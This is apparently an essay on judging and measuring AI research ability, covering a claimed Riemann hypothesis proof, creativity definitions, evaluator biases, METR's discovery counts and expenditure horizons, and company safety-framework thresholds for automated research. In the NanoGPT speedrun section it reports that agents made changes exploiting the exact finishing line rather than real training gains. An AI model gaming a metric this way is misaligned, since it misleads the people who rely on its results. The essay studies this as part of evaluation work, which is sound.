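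A better test of whether a proof contains an idea is whether the idea works elsewhere. On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, which belong to number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. The extension keeps the central comparison between nearly matching upper and lower bounds on one determinant of repeated theta lifts, and applies it to new geometric objects. It relies on three results from the literature, and Lean has checked the deduction of the main theorems from those results.

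The Riemann proof would be hard to extend so quickly if it were only a collection of special cases, so the method contains at least one idea that others can reuse. It is less clear who had that idea, because Alpöge was involved. Axiom Math is an AI company, so a successful extension doesn't establish that any person understands the method well. An evaluator could separate these questions by giving Claude a related problem without Alpöge's guidance and asking it to predict, before it tries, which steps will still work.

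### Posing problems and forming concepts

Mathematicians may also object that solving a problem is the smaller part of research, because someone must first notice that a question is worth asking and often has to invent the concept needed to ask it. Epoch noted in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. It added that only an analysis of the solutions could show which problems had needed new theory. The Riemann proof, which came later, is the obvious candidate for a solution that needed new theory. Its reliance on Stepanov's method and theta lifts suggests that it combines known techniques, but its use of long chains of lifts to imitate multiplicity looks more like a new technique.

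Some evidence suggests that models can notice results nobody asked for. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but the attempt produced a different new result about the zeta function. Claude volunteered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician then examined the work. Although people had chosen the subject, recognising that a by-product deserves a paper is a small instance of Barkeshli and colleagues' sixth criterion, which requires an agent to pick out its own discoveries.

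If insight required posing good questions, most of the experts who failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis would have failed that requirement too, since they were working on Riemann's question. It makes more sense to treat posing questions as a separate skill with its own test. That test would be much harder to keep stable, because the value of a new definition becomes clear only when other people find uses for it, whereas a proof is already correct or incorrect on the day it appears. Bloom expects that the true importance of a solution may take years or decades to become evident, and that of a new concept could easily take as long.

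## Do judges change their standards when the author is an AI or the answer is known?

If the importance of a new concept can take decades to emerge, judges' standards could change in the meantime. Learning that an AI had the idea, or that the idea worked, might sway judges even though the idea itself hasn't changed. Psychologists have run experiments on both effects, but rarely with mathematics.

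### Does the author's name change the rating?

In the usual experiment, researchers show people the same works and vary only who they say made them. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche and colleagues, 2023) used AI-generated pictures and randomly labelled each one as made by a person or by an AI. Participants liked the pictures labelled as human-made more and rated them higher for beauty, profundity and worth. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with more than 27,000 participants, and found that disclosing the use of AI lowered ratings by about 6 per cent on average, for example from 5 to 4.7.

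Other researchers found this effect only sometimes or not at all. Hong and Curran (2019) tested 288 people and found that the label made no general difference to how they rated the artistic value of pictures, although people who believed that AI cannot make art did rate differently. Magni, Park and Chao ran four experiments with 2,039 people, who rated supposedly AI-made products as less creative only in some cases. Participants consistently assumed that the AI had made less effort, which accounted for the lower ratings. Effort isn't part of the standard definition of creativity or of Simonton's formula, so a judge who marks an idea down for lack of effort is using a different standard.

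None of these experiments used a theorem or a scientific result. The closest evidence is an experiment with human authors, in which Huber and colleagues (*Nobel and Novice*, 2022) sent reviewers a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known colleague, Sabiou Inoua. Rejection was recommended by 23 per cent of reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 48 per cent of those who saw no name, and 65 per cent of those who saw only Inoua's. An author's name can therefore greatly change experts' verdicts on the same research, but it is less clear whether mathematicians would treat an AI's name more like Inoua's or, after the results of 2026, more like Smith's.

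Knowing that the author is an AI also gives a judge good reason to check for invented citations and for proofs reproduced from training data, since language models sometimes produce both. But if the work passes those checks, the judge has no reason to score it lower than the same work by a person.

### Does knowing the answer change the rating?

The classic experiment on hindsight bias is Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those who had learned that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they also gave a higher probability to the outcome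 they had read about. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they could not ignore it.

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found the same bias in judgements about scientific experiments. People who had read a result were more confident that it would recur than people who had only imagined getting it. The bias shrank when people had to explain how the opposite result could have happened.

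Gregory Mandel, a law professor, tested hindsight bias in judgments of inventions in *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006). He asked mock jurors whether a solution to a problem in teaching baseball would have been obvious. Of those who did not know the inventor's solution, 24 per cent said yes, compared with 76 per cent of those who did. Using these shares as *v* in Simonton's formula would cut the non-obviousness term (1 − *v*) from 0.76 to 0.24, and so reduce the invention's creativity score by about two-thirds.

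Hindsight bias affects judgements of human work too, so it doesn't by itself put AI at a disadvantage. It does if judges use what people said beforehand to estimate how hard a human discovery was, but estimate how hard an AI's discovery was after reading the answer. Open problems offer some protection against this bias, because a record of failed attempts is evidence that the problem was hard, even if the solution looks obvious afterwards.

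### What would have changed the sceptics' minds in 2025?

A public dispute shows how standards change outside the laboratory. Since 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been asking why language models that had memorised so much human knowledge had discovered nothing with it. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes his argument that "even a moderately intelligent person" who knew that much would notice, for example, that a cure for one symptom might also work for another. Tyler Cowen, who posted the question, had joked in 2023 that the models had made such connections but nobody had asked them, though by February 2025 he was less sure.

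That month the AI researcher Cole Wyeth went further, writing that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science and had proved no theorem that anyone cared about. Abram Demski then asked readers for counterexamples and offered a second-hand story about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model diagnosed the fault and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online.

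One reader suggested FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that made progress on the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each of *n* dimensions without any three lying on a line. FunSearch found 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. It had a language model write programs, scored them automatically, and fed the best ones back to the model, repeating this about a million times.

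A reply dismissed this as a poor example, partly because the model had been "finetuned specifically for mathematics". That appears to be wrong. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (Duede, 2025) reports that the model's developers had tuned it on computer code and had not trained it to solve mathematical problems. The reply's other objection, that the model was only one part of a larger system, is more reasonable because it concerns who or what deserves the credit.

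Another reader complained that someone could argue against any example. Wyeth conceded there was no hard line, but said proving any open conjecture "not constructed for the purpose" would count. He also said the standard was "conceptual knowledge production".

Another case soon tested the exception for purpose-built conjectures. Ghrist, Gould and Lopez had written a mathematics paper with a language model, which suggested a conjecture and found a proof that they considered clearer than their own. Wyeth said this changed his view slightly. He objected that people had proved the result first and that it might not be new, which are both good reasons for doubt. But he added that if the mathematicians had mainly been experimenting with the model, the case seemed to fall under his exception. This stretches the exception considerably, because inventing a conjecture as an easy target for AI is different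 from using AI to tackle a genuine conjecture out of curiosity. Under the broader exception, a company could never satisfy Wyeth by solving a famous problem to show off its model.

In April 2025 Patel put his question to the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. To illustrate the kind of discovery he found missing, he described a man who noticed that magnesium deficiency and migraines have similar effects on the brain, which led to a treatment. Alexander replied that people don't automatically make such connections either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps", but few notice that they share a root until they read an etymological dictionary. Patel countered with the example of David Anthony, who inferred from shared words for wheels and horses that many languages of India and Europe had a common origin. Alexander thought this took a gifted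 expert years of work and some luck, so it was a poor guide to what anyone with a good memory would do.

Kokotajlo suggested three reasons for the lack of discoveries: perhaps nobody had seriously built software to make models look for connections, the models were too small, or their training had not rewarded this kind of thinking. Under any of these explanations, models could still make discoveries later. The essayist Gwern, also replying to Patel, observed that major breakthroughs are by definition extremely rare, but that tens of millions of people had by then used chatbots seriously. Neither side had estimated how many discoveries people would have made in the same number of hours of work, so it was hard to say how surprising the lack of discoveries was.

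RAND's June 2025 commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* predicted that the dispute would continue because "novel" and "useful" are vague. It suggested that a new concept would be more conclusive evidence if people could understand it once someone explained it and could use it to reach further insights.

### Which conditions did later results meet?

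Quanta Magazine calls OpenAI's unit distance disproof of May 2026 the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The result met some of the conditions from 2025, though not all of them:

| Condition | Set by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Connect existing knowledge to make a discovery | Patel | He accepts the unit distance result as an example |
| Prove an open conjecture not constructed for the purpose | Wyeth | The unit distance result fits, as do several minor Erdős results |
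| Produce conceptual knowledge | Wyeth | He gave no test for this |
| Produce a new concept that people can understand and build on | RAND | People improved the unit distance result within weeks, but it mainly connected known ideas |

Wyeth's two conditions can lead to opposite verdicts. Taken literally, the first was met when Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved Erdős problem 1051, although DeepMind's own researchers rated the novelty of that result as minor. Someone applying the second could still reject a much more important proof for combining existing concepts. Sceptics and enthusiasts who hold both standards can choose between them after seeing the result.

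In late 2025 Wyeth still saw no very convincing original insights from language models, but he admitted that he had underestimated how much they would improve. He later lost a bet after Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on a benchmark than he had expected, and said he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not. So he changed his forecast without first deciding that the models had original insights.

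In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson on 30 June 2026, Patel described the unit distance result as the kind of connection he had asked for. He then said he was "totally moving the goalpost" and proposed two harder tests: coming up with interesting problems, and inventing concepts that create or unify fields.

Sanderson agreed that these abilities matter but doubted they could become benchmarks, because nobody can say exactly when a conjecture is good enough. Patel's example was group theory, the study of symmetry that grew out of Évariste Galois's work on equations. He thought it could take a century to verify that such a concept was useful. Sanderson added that human judges had rejected Galois's papers, partly because they were incomplete and hard to follow.

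Patel's change seems fair because he first acknowledged that AI had passed the old test and then set new ones. The new tests also weren't invented to exclude the unit distance result. In a February 2026 research roundup, three months before that result, Anthropic had argued that evaluations would have to move from solving problems to generating questions.

Acknowledging the pass also means accepting it as evidence. Suppose a sceptic thinks that a model capable of insight had an 80 per cent chance of making a discovery by some date, and a model incapable of it only a 10 per cent chance. If no discovery appears, the odds that the model is capable should fall to about 22 per cent of their previous value (0.2 ÷ 0.9), and if one does appear, they should rise eightfold (0.8 ÷ 0.1). The sceptic can avoid the second conclusion only by saying that both kinds of model were equally likely to make the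 discovery, in which case the earlier lack of discoveries was not evidence either.

### Should definitions of creativity change because of AI?

Some scholars have changed the definition of creativity itself. *The Standard Definition of Creativity*, which Mark Runco co-wrote in 2012, requires originality and effectiveness. In 2023, Runco proposed adding authenticity and intentionality in *Updating the Standard Definition of Creativity to Account for the Artificial Creativity of AI*.

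The best argument for his proposal is that the old definition took intention for granted. In 2012 psychologists mostly studied human creators, who usually intend to make what they make, so they had little need to mention it. AI can produce original and effective work without any clear intention, so psychologists must now decide whether they had been using "creativity" to describe only the work or also the person's motives. They could reasonably decide that they had meant both, and it would be fair to add that assumption to the definition.

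Kim and Runco's formula gives an AI working alone a zero for intention without measuring its intentions. A fair version would assess intention in both human and AI authors. Evaluators might check whether the author chose the goal, whether it kept the idea for a reason, and whether the result reflects its own commitments or somebody else's instructions. Some human work would lose points too, such as a commissioned piece in a style the artist dislikes. An AI system might still score low on all of these questions, but the score would be based on evidence.

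The philosophers Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes hold that creativity requires agency. A snowflake can have a new and beautiful pattern, but nobody calls it creative, because no agent is responsible for the pattern. Xie (2025) explains in *Human Creativity and AI* that Stokes regards creativity as a form of praise, and that we do not praise people for accidents. This view was not designed to exclude language models, and the argument applies equally to humans, since someone who knocks over paint pots gets no credit for the picture the paint makes.

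Maria Kronfeldner, whom Xie also discusses, instead stresses spontaneity, meaning that creative ideas come without planning. For example, Kekulé is said to have found the benzene ring in a daydream about a snake eating its own tail. Xie reconciles the two views by arguing that intention guides the work as a whole while particular ideas arrive unplanned. On this account, Kekulé counts as creative because he was trying to understand benzene and recognised what the daydream meant.

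An AI agent that pursues a problem for hours, drops bad approaches and keeps good ones has at least some of the same structure. Whether this amounts to agency depends on the theory. No existing capability evaluation can detect agency if it requires consciousness, but if it requires only acting for reasons and correcting one's mistakes, evaluators can look for it in the record of the agent's work. On either theory, agency determines whether the system deserves praise, but a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will supply the ideas in AI research needs to know only whether it will keep producing them.

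### Guo's proposal to subtract what AI can do

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) proposes that mathematicians assess one another by subtracting from a paper every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. What remains is the human contribution, which may include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept.

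Guo's best argument is that the rule removes the need to guess who used AI. Evaluators can't reliably detect hidden use from the prose, so he applies the same baseline to every paper. Authors who disclose their use of AI are then at no disadvantage to those who conceal it. The rule also directs credit to the work that still needs people. Guo compares AI to high-speed rail, which takes a mathematician much farther but does not choose the destination.

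The drawback is that the baseline rises as AI improves. Suppose a mathematician publishes a proof in March that depends on a clever lemma. No AI tool can find the lemma then, so she gets credit for finding it. In September a new model finds it in ten minutes, and a hiring committee that applies Guo's rule subtracts it, even though neither her paper nor what is known about how she wrote it has changed. Evaluators could correct this by using the tools available when she did the work, much as patent examiners consider what was known before an application. They would have to keep the old models running and stop them from finding her published proof.

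Even with that correction, the rule could not show whether AI has insights, because an evaluator who subtracts everything AI can reproduce, however brilliant, always ends up with a purely human remainder. That suits Guo's purpose of evaluating a paper as a human contribution. The reasoning becomes circular only if someone cites the remainder as proof that machines lack creativity.

### Chess, Go and proof

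People in AI have long complained about the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. But people have good reason to revise a test after a machine passes it if they can show that the test measured the wrong thing, and if the same objection would apply to a human who passed in the same way.

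Chess is a case where revising the standard was justified. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat every human at chess would have general intelligence. In 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter said he had been wrong to think that chess required thought. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter's original claim was a prediction that chess skill at that level would come with general intelligence, and Deep Blue refuted it.

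Psychologists had already found evidence in humans that skill at chess need not indicate a broader ability. Chase and Simon (1973) showed players chess positions for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct the board. A master did far better than a beginner with positions from real games, but the advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. The master had learned the patterns of chess and did not have a better memory in general.

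Chess moves may still be creative. Someone who calls a surprising sacrifice inspired when a grandmaster plays it, but mere calculation when a program does, needs evidence that the two reached it differently, since grandmasters also calculate. A critic who says that only the result matters, but makes an exception for machines, has changed the standard to exclude them.

In Go, the result led at least one expert to raise his opinion of an AI. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which it had calculated a human player would have a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing. In Simonton's terms, this is a very low *p* for human players. Lee later said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, until that move convinced him it was creative.

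Later evidence showed that a program can be strong at Go without understanding it robustly. According to Guo, the professional Ke Jie explained how to beat Go programs by making apparently foolish moves until they misread an unusual shape, then capturing a large group of stones. Controlled studies found that weak opponents could beat superhuman programs by exploiting similar blind spots. Researchers can try the same trick on people, so a program's falling for it is a fair reason to doubt that the program understands Go as a professional does. But it's no reason to deny that Move 37 was original, because a player with a serious blind spot can still have a brilliant idea.

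In mathematics, some critics discount AI proofs because they use known methods. According to an essay from the Mathematical Association of America, the model behind the unit distance result also used known methods. It assumed that Erdős might be wrong and tried strategies mathematicians had already written about until one succeeded. But the essay adds that a graduate student who had done this "would now be a celebrity". A critic who would have credited the student with insight cannot deny the model the same credit because it used known methods. The comparison doesn't prove that either had an insight, since people can become famous for persistence or luck.

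Duede offers a standard that applies to people as well as to AI. He writes that philosophers broadly agree an approach is not creative if it depends centrally on guessing, luck, a random process or mechanically checking every possibility. For example, a computer can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. Both methods give the right answer, but only Gauss used the structure of the problem. A person who added the numbers one by one would get no more credit for creativity than the computer.

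Duede accepts some methods that use a lot of computing, such as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map. A computer checked a long list of cases, but Appel and Haken had first worked out mathematically why that finite list covered infinitely many maps, so Duede counts the proof as an exercise of mathematical expertise. He thinks FunSearch's method was probably creative too, but not mathematically creative, because only the scoring program contained anything specific to the cap set problem. By the same rule, he would deny immunological creativity to physicists who designed a vaccine using only statistical mechanics. The rule is therefore consistent, but it measures whether the solver used a field's own expertise, which may not be what an evaluator of research ability wants to know.

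Judges can also commit to a standard before they know what a solution will look like. In the June interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson was asked what it would mean for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem. He said it would depend on the solution. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis connected two existing fields, it would fit the strengths that models already had. If it required a new body of theory, he would expect an AI with that ability to affect much more than mathematics. Five months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. People could compare it with the distinction Sanderson had already drawn, so they can't accuse him of inventing that distinction to belittle the result. They may still disagree about whether the long chains of theta lifts that Alpöge described are a new theory.

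### When developers lower the standard

Developers and their supporters can make the opposite mistake by deciding after seeing a result that it was the kind of discovery everyone had been waiting for. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists credited them with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". The RAND writer who quotes this claim had found no example of a language model making a new conceptual discovery. Without a stated standard, nobody could check whether the scientists meant ideas new to the world, new to themselves or just worth trying. OpenAI's later claim about ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems was specific enough for Bloom to refute.

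Commenters in Demski's discussion had a similar dispute about Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes scientific hypotheses. It suggested five hypotheses about how bacteria become superbugs, one of which matched an answer that José Penadés's team had verified but not yet published. One commenter objected that if you already know the answer, one of several guesses is likely to sound like it. If each guess has a 15 per cent chance of seeming close enough, the chance that at least one of five seems close enough is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. Another commenter replied that guessing does not work on hard problems. If each guess has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 0.5 per cent.

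The dispute was therefore about how much relevant information the system already had. A later commenter reported that the team had published a related finding and given it to the system. This raises the chance of a correct guess and weakens the claim that the system independently solved a problem that had taken people years, though the match still has some value. An evaluator could have estimated the effect by giving the same material to biologists who didn't know the answer and asking each for five hypotheses.

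Guo advises reading company announcements partly as business communication, and separating the theorem, its proof, its origin and its verification from the publicity before judging the mathematics. Another useful check is whether experts would care about the result if they didn't know an AI had produced it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans for 80 years* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt as saying that the unit distance disproof was the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself", which implies that earlier ones had interested him mainly as signs of what AI might do next.

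## Can research ability be measured without judging insight?

Measuring AI research ability may not require deciding whether a result is exciting, original or merely the product of a search. People who make decisions about AI usually need to know how much research gets done, and they can count finished research without defining creativity. For example, a government considering stricter security rules for an AI company needs to know how fast the company's models are improving. The danger is the same whether the improvements come from a new theory or from many small adjustments.

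Counting outcomes also does well on the four tests of stability. An evaluator can decide in January what to count in December. Judges rarely disagree about whether a security flaw exists, and the flaw is equally real whether a person or a machine found it. The total for 2026 will still be correct in 2030, even if finding such flaws has become routine by then.

### Has AI increased the rate of discovery?

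METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, took this approach in August 2026. It counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The rates in this table assume that each project's pace continues for the rest of the year:

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 | 2026 finds credited to AI |
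|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

METR thought that mathematics had probably sped up too, but the evidence was weaker. It used lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up earlier, so nobody could have picked the problems to suit AI. By August, AI had helped to settle three questions on these lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. Such small numbers prove little. For example, mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list from 2019 to 2025, or about 1.9 a year. In the next eight months or so, people and AI systems resolved three more, one of them only in part. The old rate predicts about 1.2 in that time, and at that rate three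 or more would be resolved by chance about 13 per cent of the time.

METR found no clear change in the pace of improvement across seven measures of algorithmic efficiency. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. AI systems set some recent speed records for training small neural networks, but the records were not broken noticeably faster than before.

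These differences between fields have several possible explanations. Companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws, which may account for much of that increase. AI may also be better at some kinds of problems than others. Or companies may be keeping discoveries secret, which seems especially likely for better ways of training AI.

Later results strengthen the case for mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis was on David Hilbert's list from 1900, Smale's list and the list of Millennium Prize problems. In August, METR could not credit AI with solving anything on Hilbert's list or the Millennium list. But an early count can be too high. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October. The next day, the company revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because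 a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

### What would people have achieved for the same money?

Evaluators could instead give a model open problems and count its new results, but METR considers such a benchmark hard to interpret. The score would depend on which problems the evaluator chose, whether the model had already seen related answers, and how much people helped it. It would also depend on the budget, because a model that can make more attempts will usually find more results.

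METR's "expenditure horizon" accounts for budget by comparing agents and people who spend the same amount. It is the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress on a problem. The agent does better below that budget, and people do better above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. From interviews with two of them, METR estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. Suppose an agent finds some quick improvements and then gets stuck:

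| Money spent | Agent's improvement | People's improvement at $2,500 per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $1,500 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| $3,250 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | 1.3% | 4.0% |

This agent's expenditure horizon is $3,250. In METR's actual runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of about $3,300 and GPT-5.5 one of about $2,300. The older models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs, so their horizons were zero. Companies have since released much stronger models, so these figures don't show what AI can do now.

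The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people need $1,000 for each 1 per cent, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120. If they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. At the lowest estimate, GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. The estimate of human costs is probably too low, because METR left out about 500 hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas.

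The measure also involves some judgement. The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70 per cent of them. He rejected some because they exploited the exact finishing line and would not help anyone train another model. He also thought the agents mostly adjusted settings, which he didn't consider very novel. An agent can therefore have a respectable horizon without any new ideas, although one contestant told METR that ideas were the bottleneck.

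The measure also stops working if agents outperform people at every budget, because the two curves never cross. Other tests may have similar problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Which research tasks can agents finish alone?

A company can also count how many of its own researchers' tasks AI completes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates from November 2026 for tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

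| Tasks handed to agents | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25% (August to October) |

Success rates vary between kinds of task, which makes the overall trend hard to interpret. Suppose researchers give agents only monitoring and serving code, and the agents always succeed at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of serving tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36 per cent. If it grows to half, the rate rises to 52 per cent, although the agents have not improved at either kind of task. OpenAI gives a similar warning because its researchers may have changed what they delegate.

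These percentages also leave out work that researchers keep for themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) notes that people still judge which ideas to pursue and that high-level planning is a minimal share of what agents write. If researchers never ask an agent for a new research direction, its inability to find one cannot lower its success rate. So 46 per cent of delegated tasks may be a much smaller share of all research work.

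Measures of activity are weaker evidence still. The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as before. But six agents don't necessarily do six times the research of one. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that standard growth models wrongly assume that any number of researchers can work in parallel. Someone has to divide the work and combine the results, and some experiments can't start until others finish.

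OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. According to EconoTimes, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing power. This indicates how much researchers value the agents' help without requiring anyone to judge whether it is creative, but the question was hypothetical.

### How do safety frameworks define automated research?

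AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify which abilities would require stronger precautions. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. In their 2025 versions, all three defined automated AI research by the amount of work AI could do or by the pace of progress:

| Company | Threshold for the work AI can do | Threshold for the pace of progress |
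|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would; at a higher level, acts as a superhuman research scientist | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | Fully automates the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Fits two years of average progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year |
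| Google DeepMind | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

None of these definitions mentions new ideas. A superhuman research scientist would presumably need them, but OpenAI's definition includes no test for them. Leaving new ideas out makes sense if the purpose is to decide when precautions are needed, because fast progress is dangerous whatever its source.

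Thresholds of this kind can still cause disputes. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup just below twofold and described a higher figure as plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

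METR's own measurement, published in November, is no more precise. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but had no controlled experiment to test this. Evaluators would therefore have to fix the calculation in advance, as well as the threshold of two, or they could still reach opposite verdicts by choosing different calculations afterwards.

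Companies have assessed job-based thresholds partly by asking staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. An opinion survey about whether AI can do a researcher's job seems no more objective than one about whether it has had an insight.

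### What can a count miss?

A total can rise because of many minor results. Of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities credited to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers used also rose much less than the number of known vulnerabilities. An evaluator can weight each vulnerability by its severity, which security experts already rate. Mathematics has no equally established scale, so weighting theorems brings back the disputes about importance that counting was supposed to avoid.

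It is also often unclear whether people or AI deserve the credit. Nearly all the AI credits for cURL name a security company that uses AI, not the method it used, so they don't show how much its staff contributed. The same problem arises inside AI companies. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, AI had begun to contribute the kind of ideas that matter most for forecasts, but a model's benchmark score would be the same whether people or AI had supplied them.

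Some measures are almost certain to miss such a change. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, weighting each task by how long a person would need for it. By that method, in a 200-hour project whose decisive idea takes two hours, Claude would lead 99 per cent of the work if it did everything except have the idea, and 1 per cent if it had only the idea. A forecaster who thinks ideas will limit progress would consider the second case more important.

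Companies may not publish the discoveries that matter most. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said it did this to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That may well be a good reason, but it makes better training ideas less likely to appear in a public count. METR's August records could therefore show no acceleration in algorithms while progress inside the companies was speeding up.

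Even when companies publish everything, counting rare ideas is a slow way to detect a change in how often they arrive. Suppose ideas as important as the transformer arrive at random, on average once every three years. The probability of a year without one is then about 72 per cent. If AI tripled the rate to one a year, that probability would still be about 37 per cent. An evaluator who initially thought both rates equally likely would still give the faster rate a probability of about one in three after a year without such an idea. An important idea also counts as a single discovery until other people have built on it, so the total rises too late to be useful as a warning.

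### Does insight matter if it doesn't change outcomes?

A defender of outcome measures can reply that these objections only show that outcomes should be counted better. If insight limits research, research will slow down wherever AI can't supply that insight. If research keeps speeding up, either AI has insight or the research didn't need it. On this view, insight matters only if it affects outcomes, which evaluators can measure directly.

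This reply is convincing for decisions that depend on how fast research is going now. It works less well for forecasts, because different causes can produce the same speed. Take the earlier assumption that having ideas takes a tenth of the time in AI research. If AI makes everything else *k* times as fast and doesn't help with ideas at all, research as a whole runs this many times as fast:

speed = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ *k*)

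With *k* = 2.1, research runs about 1.9 times as fast, the same as METR's main estimate for Anthropic. But an AI that made every part of research 1.9 times as fast, including the ideas, would produce the same figure. The two cases give different figures only as AI improves. When *k* reaches 100, research runs about 9 times as fast if the AI doesn't help with ideas, and 100 times as fast if it speeds up every part a hundredfold.

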